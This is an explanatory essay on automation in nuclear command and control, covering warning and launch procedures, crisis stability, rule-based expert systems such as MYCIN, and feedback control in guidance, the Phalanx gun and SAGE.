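# Expert Systems and Feedback Control in Nuclear Command: Their Uses, Their Slow Adoption and Their Effect on Stability

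## Nuclear command and control, and what stability means

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, people, procedures and communications links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version has roughly 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems also handle the slower work of planning strikes and keeping track of the forces.

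Machines have done part of the work of nuclear command and control since the 1950s, and most of them are rule-based systems or feedback controllers. A rule-based system is a program that follows if-then rules written by people, and an expert system is a rule-based system that holds specialists' knowledge as many separate rules. A feedback controller repeatedly measures the gap between the actual and desired state of something and acts to close it. Unlike most current AI, neither depends on learning patterns from data. Analysts disagree about whether this kind of automation makes nuclear war more or less likely, and their arguments depend heavily on what happens in the minutes between the first sign of an attack and a launch.

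### From warning to launch

The American sequence is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from declassified papers, official documents and interviews with former officials. The sequence begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat from a large missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and forward it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

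*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes the next step, assessment. Staff combine the sensor reports with intelligence, confirm by voice with the sensor sites what the automated displays show, and pass the result to a commander, who judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The United States also uses dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, usually a radar against an infrared satellite. A fault or a trick of the light that causes a false warning from one sensor is unlikely to cause one from the other.

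Sources differ on how strong a safeguard the second sensor provides. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle thinks officials could notify the president a few minutes after launch, before ground radars could detect anything, and that a president under pressure might order a launch without waiting for them. The Pentagon says only that two sources "help clarify the operational situation", which describes a strong practice but not a strict requirement.

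The president makes the decision and needs nobody's agreement. Officers convene an emergency conference by secure line, and the head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a book of prepared strikes. One former aide compared the simplified list of strikes to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can choose a prepared strike, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait. The nuclear codes, on a card that the president carries, only prove the president's identity and cannot launch weapons.

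The Pentagon command centre encrypts the order as a message of about 150 characters and broadcasts it. Launch crews compare its codes with those on cards from a locked safe. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

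Other nuclear-armed states have to do these things too, but they do them differently. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) found in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that national systems are technically dissimilar and have no common standards of performance. India and Pakistan, for example, place the decision under collective bodies.

### The minutes available

A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that.

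Knight-Boyle estimates that radar would first confirm an intercontinental missile about 10 minutes after its launch, that sending an order would take about one minute, and that land-based missiles would fire about two minutes after that. In a 30-minute flight, this leaves about 17 minutes to assess the radar data, find the president, explain the options, decide and authenticate the order. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than 10 of those minutes. If the missile came from a submarine offshore, about 12 minutes would remain for everything before the order is sent, including detection. These figures are approximate, and the time to radar detection in particular varies with the launch point.

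Leaders need to decide quickly only if they want to fire before the attack lands. American submarines take about 15 minutes to launch after receiving an order, but there is little need to hurry because an attacker would first have to find them. In other circumstances, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, as the retired general Jack Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

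### Second strike, launch on warning and crisis stability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable force. This requires working command and control as well as weapons that survive. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, observes that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and argues that weaknesses in command and control undermine this assumption. A surviving submarine is no use for retaliation if nobody is left to send it an order. Similar doubts date back to at least 1958, when, as Narang and Sagan recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that thermonuclear weapons on both sides did not automatically produce a balance.

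A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may plan to launch on warning. It would fire after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive, so that its missiles are not destroyed in their silos. If the warning were false, the state would be starting a nuclear war.

In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, argued that the United States should give up the option of prompt launch and build a command system that could reliably order retaliation after an attack. Defenders of prompt launch answer, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president is always free to wait, that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The claim about ambiguous signals seems sound in ordinary times, but it is weaker during a confrontation, when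 a president would more readily believe that the same signal meant an attack.

Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) treats this as the core of the broader concept of strategic stability, and adds that war is still possible in a stable situation but should come only if someone deliberately chooses it. The pressure to strike first comes largely from vulnerability. If a first strike seems able to disable one side's forces or command links, its opponent has a reason to strike early, and the vulnerable side, knowing this, may be driven to act before it is hit.

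### Wrong warnings and unwanted escalation

A warning system can go wrong by raising an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or by not raising one when there is (a false negative). With the same sensors, making the system react to fainter signs reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. Designers can learn from repeated false positives, including the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet alarm of 1983, but they have no false negatives to study because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

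The danger of a false positive depends on how the state plans to respond to a warning. If it intends to ride out an attack, it can wait to see whether any weapons detonate. Under launch on warning, someone has to find the mistake within minutes.

Fighting can also escalate without anyone wanting it to. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a state takes an escalatory action it did not intend, through a malfunction, human error or loose control of its forces. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not know that its action crosses an adversary's red line.

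The second can arise because many American NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. An enemy might disable a satellite as planned, to win a conventional battle, without realising that Washington would see an attack on its nuclear warning network. The Congressional Research Service reports that US defence officials have described attacks on NC3 as highly escalatory. The remedies for such an unknown red line are talking to the adversary and keeping nuclear and conventional systems apart, since better locks and more careful testing help only against accidents.

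A launch in response to a false alarm fits neither definition neatly, since the leader means to launch but does so because of a machine fault or a technician's mistake.

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders expect the people who run nuclear forces to ensure that the weapons always fire when properly ordered and never fire otherwise. Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used formerly classified archives to describe American close calls, wrote that the military had been "asked to do the impossible". In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he credited the phrase "always/never dilemma" to a fellow political scientist, Peter Feaver. Sagan concluded there that the Cold War commands had performed less well than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He attributed the problems to the limits of organisations,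 not incompetence.

Measures that serve one of the two demands often harm the other. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) gives the example of pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. An enemy can then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leader, which serves the "always" demand. But more people can start a nuclear war, and one of them may be confused or disobedient, which harms the "never" demand.

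Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, but only in major attacks when they had no time or means to reach him. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser warned that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Knight-Boyle describes standing orders, in force from 1957 to 1968 under the code name Furtherance, that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This was an if-then rule for people to carry out, and it applied whether or not China had anything to do with the attack. Lyndon Johnson revised the orders in 1968 on the unanimous advice of the officials he consulted, and the last formal pre-delegation appears to have ended in 1992. Better warning and communications reduced the need for pre-delegation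 by letting a president stay in command in situations where only delegation would once have been fast enough.

Saltini and colleagues make the same distinction between positive controls, which ensure that weapons work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and negative controls, which prevent any other use. They class a fully automated launch system as a positive control, along with hardened communications. Such a system could retaliate even if nobody were left alive to give the order, but it would act just as readily on a false positive.

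### What the machine does and what the person does

Writers on this subject use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" loosely. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, for instance, generally apply both "automated" and "autonomous" to rule-based systems that perform tasks on their own. The terms can be usefully separated by how much processing happens between the trigger and the act. An automatic device, such as a tripwire, gives one fixed response to one trigger. An automated system, such as an airliner's autopilot, takes in several inputs and applies rules its designers set in advance, so someone who knows the rules can in principle predict the result. An autonomous system has a goal and some freedom in how to reach it, and even its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. The boundaries are blurry, but most of the older machinery in nuclear command is automatic or automated.

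A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether because of doubt, death or a broken communications line, only the second machine acts. For a nuclear launch, a human in the loop therefore favours "never" and a human on the loop favours "always".

Stated American policy is to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. How close the Soviet Perimeter system came to doing so is disputed. According to Saltini and colleagues, software already assesses incoming threats, reports the readiness of forces, presents options and composes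 the launch message once a person has decided. The president still makes the decision, but relies on information that software helped to assemble.

### How much is secret

Governments classify much of the detail, including much of what matters most here, such as how warning software weighs its inputs. Feaver cautioned senators that actual operations depend on details outsiders cannot assess with confidence. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred the main function of several subsystems from open sources.

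The public account therefore rests on a few kinds of evidence, all with weaknesses. Declassified papers are the most reliable and supply most of what is known about pre-delegation, but they usually describe arrangements that ended decades ago. Interviews cover more recent practice but depend on memory and on what people are willing to disclose. They also conflict. Some people with experience of the process told Knight-Boyle or earlier researchers that word of an attack might reach the president through an ordinary call to a mobile phone, while a former head of Strategic Command and a former Pentagon planner described a formal procedure. Audits by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, are useful on cost and delay but much less so on how the system would behave in a war. Official handbooks and testimony describe only how the system is supposed to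 work.

Nearly all of this material is American. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* acknowledges that researchers infer many other states' command systems from their broader nuclear strategies.

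## How rule-based expert systems reason

Because so much warning software is classified, rule-based reasoning is easiest to examine in a civilian program, MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. The researchers published their tests, failures and some of their internal arguments, and Buchanan and Shortliffe collected much of this material in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984).

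### The parts of an expert system

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an expert system should give expert-level answers to complex problems, be understandable and accept new knowledge easily. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, a general program that finds the rules relevant to a case and draws conclusions from them. The inference engine of MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford, contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could remove the medical rules and reuse the rest, as EMYCIN, for other problems in medicine and engineering.

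Van Melle's chapter *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN grew to about 500 rules.

The engine also needs a working memory to hold the facts of the current case that the user or an instrument has supplied or the rules have produced. MYCIN stored each fact as an object, an attribute, a value and a number for certainty, such as "organism 1, identity, *Pseudomonas*, 0.8". The facts in working memory change with every patient, while the rules stay the same.

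The last part is the explanation facility. A doctor who did not see the point of a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. In one of van Melle's examples, the question is whether the laboratory added a certain enzyme to a blood sample. The first WHY shows that the answer helps decide whether the organism is a contaminant, and a second WHY shows that this bears on whether the patient has a significant disease. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion MYCIN had already reached.

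### Forward and backward chaining

Five invented rules for a missile-warning centre show how an engine links rules together. Real warning software is far more elaborate.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | a satellite detects an intense heat source for more than a minute | a large rocket has taken off |
| Missile | a large rocket has taken off, and no state has announced a space launch | the rocket is a missile |
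| Path | the rocket is a missile, and satellite data show it heading for home territory | an attack is under way |
| Radar | a ground radar tracks an object falling towards home territory | an attack is under way |
| Alert | an attack is under way | alert the commander |

Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. Suppose a satellite has detected an intense heat source for two minutes, no state has announced a space launch, and the satellite data show the rocket heading for home territory. The engine compares these facts with the "if" side of every rule. Only the Launch rule matches at first, so the engine adds "a large rocket has taken off" to working memory. The Missile rule now matches as well, and its conclusion allows the Path rule to fire, which triggers the Alert rule. The Radar rule does not fire because the radar has not detected anything.

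Backward chaining works from a hypothesis back to the facts needed to support it. When an operator asks whether an attack is under way, the engine finds two rules with that conclusion, Path and Radar. The Path rule requires the rocket to be a missile, which leads back to the Missile rule and from there to the Launch rule. The Launch rule requires a heat source, and no other rule can establish that there is one, so the engine checks the satellite data. If there is no heat source, the engine drops this line of reasoning and tries the Radar rule, and nobody has to look for announcements of space launches.

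MYCIN mainly used backward chaining. When its rules could not supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it, and if the doctor did not know, it skipped the rule that needed the fact. Backward and forward chaining reach the same conclusions from the same facts and rules, but backward chaining limits the questions to relevant ones, while forward chaining suits a steady flow of sensor data.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford book, lists the problems for which MYCIN's approach works well. These problems have a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary, involve a single snapshot of data instead of continuous monitoring, and take human experts some time to solve. Missile warning has a short list of possible answers, but the data change by the second and the officers have only minutes. By these criteria, a system like MYCIN is better suited to advising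 on plans than to judging a live warning.

### Certainty factors

The five rules above treat every conclusion as certain. MYCIN could not do this, because its medical experts would say only that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it. The team therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if the evidence supports the conclusion and negative if it counts against it. When two rules with positive factors *a* and *b* support the same conclusion, the combined factor is

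*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

If the Path rule has a factor of 0.6 and the Radar rule 0.7, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The Radar rule removes 70 per cent of the doubt that the Path rule left. The order in which the rules are combined does not affect the result, and each further supporting rule moves the total closer to 1. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each would by themselves give 0.89.

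MYCIN multiplied the factors along a chain of rules. If it is only 0.9 certain that the rocket is a missile, the Path rule contributes 0.54 instead of 0.6. For a rule with several conditions that must all hold, MYCIN used the factor of the least certain one. How the rules divide up the evidence can therefore change the answer. Satellite evidence of 0.6 and radar evidence of 0.7 give 0.88 if each supports the conclusion through its own rule, but only 0.6 if a single rule with a factor of 1 requires both.

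Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that a certainty factor measures a change in belief, so 0.88 does not mean an 88 per cent chance of attack. MYCIN's designers had tried to define the factor in terms of probability, but *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that their definition was inconsistent with the way the program combined the numbers. Heckerman repaired the definition using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive factor *CF*, the ratio is 1/(1 − *CF*). Factors of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 3.33. Multiplying these gives 8.33, which converts back to exactly 0.88.

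On this reading, a factor of 0.88 multiplies the odds of an attack by about eight. If the chance of an attack was one in 100,000 before the evidence arrived, it rises to only about eight in 100,000. If a crisis had already raised the chance to one in ten, the same evidence would raise it to about 48 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when there is an attack and when there is not. Suppose a designer adds a rule, with a factor of 0.7, that infers an attack when the satellite detects several heat sources. Sunlight reflected into the sensor might then satisfy both this rule and the Path rule. The formula would again give 0.88, although both inferences rest on the same false signal. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspapers all reported thousands of deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. Anyone who learned that the reports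 came from a single source would become less sure of the death toll, but the formula would give the same result as for independent reports.

Around 1977 the Stanford team changed how MYCIN combined evidence, in a way that would make this problem worse in a warning system. Under the original formula, one contrary rule could outweigh any number of supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN disregarded a hypothesis. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes how this led to some wrong inferences. Under the revised formula, the same evidence gives about 0.99. That was better for medicine, but if all the supporting rules relied on one dazzled satellite, a radar showing an empty sky would barely lower the total.

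MYCIN performed well despite these flaws. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors to ever coarser scales. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 for supporting evidence, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. The exact numbers evidently mattered little, partly because one drug often kills several kinds of bacteria, so a wrong diagnosis could still lead to the right treatment. But a leader deciding whether to retaliate has much less room for that kind of error.

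Shortliffe, who had helped devise certainty factors, later proposed replacing them with belief networks in a paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. These networks record which facts depend on which and apply ordinary probability theory. Such a network could represent a satellite fault as a possible common cause of both readings, so evidence of the fault would weaken both.

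### Brittleness

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original purpose and usually do not detect when a problem is beyond their limits. When he told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died first from the diarrhoea, which MYCIN had no rule for treating. MYCIN also accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient.

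McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as the doctor using it had common sense and understood its limitations. In a warning centre, the duty officer has the doctor's role. If a state announced a space launch but the notice never reached the centre, a system using the invented rules would classify the peaceful rocket as a missile and, if it seemed to be heading for home territory, report an attack. An officer might wonder why an enemy would start a nuclear war with one missile. No rule in the table covers that question. An author could add one, but the next odd case would need another.

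Horowitz and colleagues find the same pattern in rule-based automation generally, which often improves reliability in predictable settings and often performs poorly in new ones. This is an awkward limitation for a nuclear warning system, which operates under routine conditions on most days but exists to warn of an unprecedented event.

### Getting experts to state their rules

*Major Lessons from This Work* calls knowledge acquisition (turning what experts know into rules) the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Experts know more than they can readily put into words, and the first rules they propose tend to be too general. The project relied on knowledge engineers, who interviewed the experts and translated their answers into code. Attempts to work without these engineers largely failed. The experts also seemed to have less time for the work as the subject became more complicated.

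Experts also disagree with one another. Jan Aikins, a member of the team, warned in 1976 that specialists on the East Coast would probably reject certainty factors that Stanford's doctors had settled on. The project had no method for reaching a consensus between experts who used different concepts. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base coherent.

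Some certainty factors also reflected both how likely a conclusion was and how dangerous it would be to miss it. Experts gave extra weight to rules pointing to *Pseudomonas*, for example, because infections with it are often fatal and resist common antibiotics. Someone writing a rule for attack warning might likewise raise its factor out of fear of missing an attack, and an officer reading the total could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from caution.

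The Stanford group found that experts improved rules most easily by watching the program handle specific cases. Doctors had plenty of patients to study, but people who write warning rules have no real attacks to study and must rely on physics, test launches, exercises and past false alarms. These sources can show how a missile appears in sensor data, but they are a weaker guide to how an enemy would begin a war.

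### How rules interact

Van Melle writes that engineers could add, delete or change individual MYCIN rules without drastically affecting the system's overall performance. Some members of the team had doubts, according to messages they exchanged in February 1976, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Victor Yu, a doctor writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them very small certainty factors, some as low as 0.05, so that weak clues could add up. Two clues of 0.1 give a total of 0.19, below the threshold of 0.2, but a third raises it to 0.27 and the hypothesis becomes active.

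Clancey objected that the formula could combine findings that made no sense together. A doctor who saw those findings side by side would ask why the patient had received a particular drug, whereas the formula would add them up. Yu replied that he considered the findings independent. Aikins worried that a doctor in Boston might be unable to add a rule without harming the rest of Yu's system.

These worries arose while the system was being built, and the later test with rounded factors suggests that MYCIN's rules did not need finely balanced factors. Still, 500 rules form almost 125,000 pairs, and no rule writer can consider them all. The Stanford group also deliberately included overlapping rules so that MYCIN could still reach a diagnosis when a test result was missing. When all the results were available, the program had no safeguard against counting the same evidence more than once. The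 rule writers had to spot the overlaps and adjust the factors themselves.

### Reading, tracing and checking rules

But rules have the important advantage that people can examine them. An investigator can trace a wrong conclusion back through the rules that produced it and correct the faulty rule. This transparency has limits. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them. Similarly, the Launch rule includes no reason for its one-minute limit, so an engineer who inherited it could not tell whether changing the limit was safe.

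Software can also search rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a checker for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment. It listed every combination of the conditions that affected a decision and marked those where rules conflicted, duplicated each other or were missing. In one example, the dose of a drug depended on three yes-or-no conditions, which gave eight combinations. The checker found one pair of conflicting rules, one redundant pair and two combinations that no rule covered. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program that also found circular rules and conditions that could never be met.

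Such a table for the invented warning rules would include a row in which the satellite reports a missile, the radar reports nothing and the conclusion is an attack. An officer used to dual phenomenology would notice the problem at once, and the author could replace the Path and Radar rules with a single rule that requires both sensors.

For a small set of rules without certainty factors, this amounts to a proof that the rules are complete and consistent, but not that they are true. The Launch rule would pass every check and still classify a long-lasting reflection as a rocket. Suwa and colleagues add that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call the anomalies that checkers detect "highly indicative of errors", so a person must still decide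 whether each one is a real mistake.

### Comparison with learned models

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. This avoids the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and lets the model capture patterns that no expert could put into words, but it leaves no list of rules to read or check. Boulanin's edited collection *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) describes machine-learning systems as brittle, because they may fail badly on tasks slightly different from those in their training, and opaque, because people find it hard to explain why they fail. In the same year, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that an adversary could fool neural networks with specially made inputs or corrupt their training data. They concluded that the technology was not mature enough to work without human control in nuclear operations.

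Those judgements were about the models of 2019, but the shortage of data is a more lasting problem. Horowitz noted in 2026 that developers would have to train a missile-warning model on simulated attacks. Someone writing a rule also lacks data on real attacks, but can use the physics of rocket engines, and critics can see which assumptions the rule relies on. A learned model may pick up mistaken assumptions from the simulation without anyone noticing.

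### Are fixed rules AI?

Specialists disagree about whether a short chain of if-then conditions counts as AI. Horowitz and colleagues describe the rule-based automation long used in nuclear operations as "first wave" AI. In Boulanin's collection, John Borrie writes that Dead Hand, the Soviet retaliation system, was not "anything 'intelligent'" and was more like an automated telephone exchange, but Boulanin himself writes that AI and automation have been part of nuclear deterrence for decades. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that Perimeter and the Soviet warning system behind the false alarm of 1983 "did not involve AI", although he refers to "rule-based AI systems" in the same article. He mentions the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once computers can do it, which may explain some of the confusion.

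If-then rules alone do not make a system AI, because the form is much older than computers. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a collection of Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, with thousands of if-then omens, including medical ones. MYCIN counted as AI because it applied a large and easily changed body of expert knowledge to a difficult problem and could explain its answers. A system that checks a few fixed conditions and then passes on an order has none of these features, so Borrie's comparison with a telephone exchange seems to describe it better. Like other rule-based systems, however, it cannot handle a situation that its designers did not foresee.

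If older automation counts as AI, there are decades of experience with AI in nuclear systems to study, including several false alarms. Horowitz says that the use of AI in these systems is too recent for an empirical assessment of its effect on stability, and that is true of machine learning.

The definition of AI also affects what governments have promised. According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. If "AI" means only machine learning, a state could build a fully automatic launch system out of fixed rules without breaking such a pledge. A commitment to human control, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, avoids this loophole because it applies to any machine, whatever its software.

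## How feedback control works in weapons and air defence

A feedback controller runs continuously, sometimes correcting itself many times a second, whereas MYCIN took in the facts of a case, gave its advice and stopped. Militaries adopted feedback control early. Martin Hagström, in a chapter of Boulanin's collection, dates the first self-flying aircraft to the First World War and guided rockets and cruise missiles to the Second.

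### Error, gain and delay

Feedback control can keep a gun pointed at an aircraft. The target state is the direction in which the gun should point. A sensor measures where it actually points, and the difference is the error. The controller turns the gun to reduce the error, then the sensor measures again and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop because the result of each action affects the next one.

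An open-loop system carries out a plan without checking the result. A heating timer runs the boiler for two hours every morning, even in a heatwave, whereas a thermostat, which is a closed-loop system, responds to the room's temperature. A shell is open-loop once it has left the barrel, since nothing corrects its path if the wind changes. The advantage of a closed loop is that the controller can correct an error without knowing its cause. A gust of wind, a worn bearing and a wrong estimate of the aircraft's speed can all cause the gun to point off target, and the same correction deals with each.

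Whether a loop works depends largely on its gain and its delay. The gain is how strongly the controller reacts to an error of a given size. The delay is how old the measurement is by the time the controller acts on it.

Suppose the gun is pointing away from a stationary target, and at each step the controller removes a fraction *K* of the current error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*, so the error shrinks towards zero if 1 − *K* is between −1 and 1, that is, if *K* is between 0 and 2. If *K* is between 0 and 1, the gun approaches the target from one side. If *K* is between 1 and 2, the gun overshoots, but by less each time. If *K* is above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the one before.

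If each measurement arrives one step late, the new error is the current error minus *K* times the previous error. The table shows the error with and without this delay for *K* = 1.2, assuming that the delayed gun was also 10 degrees off one step before the start.

| Step | Error with fresh measurements (degrees) | Error with measurements one step old (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
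| 2 | 0.4 | −14.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −25.5 |

With fresh measurements, the gun settles almost at once. With late measurements, the gun is 2 degrees past the target at step 1 and should turn back slightly. But the controller is still responding to the old reading of 10 degrees, so it turns the gun another 12 degrees the wrong way. The later swings reach 19 and then 26 degrees, and keep growing.

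The delayed loop is stable only if *K* is below 1. At exactly 1, the errors keep repeating the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0. The limit comes from the equation *z*² = *z* − *K*, where *z* is the factor by which the error changes from one step to the next. When *K* is more than a quarter, the solutions are complex numbers of size √*K*, so the gun swings from side to side. The swings change by a factor of √*K* per step and therefore shrink only if *K* is less than 1. With measurements two steps old, the limit on *K* falls to about 0.62.

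When information reaches a controller late, the designer must therefore either shorten the delay or make the controller react more gently. A gentle controller may never catch a fast target, so air-defence engineers have worked hard to reduce delay.

### Inertial guidance

A long-range ballistic missile steers by inertial guidance, which can work without any signals from outside. Accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration, and gyroscopes track its orientation. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, and the velocities to get the position. It then calculates the velocity the missile would need at that position to coast to the target. The difference between the needed and the present velocity is the error, and the computer redirects the thrust to reduce it. When the error is close enough to zero, the thrust stops.

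This powered flight lasts only about three to five minutes. Apart from small adjustments as the missile releases its warheads, the rest of the half-hour flight is open-loop, so any remaining error has a long time to grow. A warhead released one metre per second too fast can land kilometres beyond its target.

The loop compares the needed velocity with the computer's own estimate, so it cannot detect a mistake in that estimate. If an accelerometer always reads slightly high, the error in velocity grows in proportion to time and the error in position grows with the square of time. Accelerometers also do not register gravity, so the computer calculates its pull from a stored model. Engineers have reduced these errors with more precise instruments and better maps of the Earth's gravity, and some submarine-launched missiles also take a sighting on a star.

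An enemy can do little to jam a guidance system that needs no outside signals. But the missile also receives no new information after launch, so if someone has loaded the wrong coordinates, the system will guide the warhead to the wrong place just as accurately. People choose the target and order the launch, and the automation only flies the missile.

### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles and aircraft at close range. Hagström describes a self-contained system with a radar that tracks targets and a computer that calculates their position, aims the gun and fires it. The radar also tracks the outgoing bullets. The computer uses this to measure how far a burst missed and correct the next one, so the shooting is closed-loop as well as the aiming.

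Once the crew has switched the gun to automatic, nobody has to approve a shot, because waiting for approval would take too long. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. If an operator took two seconds to read a display and approve each correction, the missile would move 600 metres each time.

People control the system mainly before it starts firing. Hagström writes that crews must follow elaborate procedures before switching it on, to make sure the surroundings are clear of anything it could mistake for an enemy. An operator can still turn the gun off, which puts a human on the loop, but ten seconds is little time to notice a mistake. The precautions matter because automatic modes in other weapons, such as the Patriot air-defence missile, have led to fatal accidents.

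### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a network of radars, computers and interceptor aircraft that defended the United States against Soviet bombers. The Air Force began work on it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a committee under the physicist George Valley found that a bomber could stay beneath American radar beams by flying low for only about a tenth of its journey. The committee proposed placing many radars close together and having one computer combine their data. MIT set up the laboratory at the Air Force's request to design a better defence.

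The old methods were also too slow. An Air Force film of the period, transcribed in *SAGE Talk Transcript*, warned that in a mass raid, fast bombers could arrive before the defenders had worked out their tracks.

In SAGE, radars sent their detections over telephone lines to a regional direction centre, where a computer turned them into tracks of each aircraft's position and course. The centre alerted air bases and missile batteries and assigned interceptors. While the interceptors flew, the computer updated the tracks and sent the pilots new directions. Afterwards the pilots reported the result, and the centre sent more aircraft if any bombers had got through. In one early test, engineers connected a B-26's autopilot to the computer, which steered the aircraft towards its target. The pilot soon saw the target and let the autopilot complete the interception.

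All this required a computer that could process radar data as they arrived. When Valley asked manufacturers for one in 1950, they dismissed him as a crackpot. MIT was already building a suitable machine, Whirlwind, originally for a flight simulator, but its memory failed every two hours on average. In 1953 the engineer Jay Forrester replaced that memory with a new kind made of tiny magnetic rings. The change doubled Whirlwind's operating speed, let it take in data four times as fast, and extended the average time between memory failures to two weeks.

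IBM built the production model, which weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes. Each direction centre had one, made up of two computers so that one could take over from the other. Both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year. The full network had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres that supervised them.

The name "semi-automatic" was accurate. Each direction centre had more than 100 stations where operators controlled the filtering of radar data, started and monitored tracks by pointing a light-sensing gun at the screen, identified aircraft, and assigned and monitored the interceptors.

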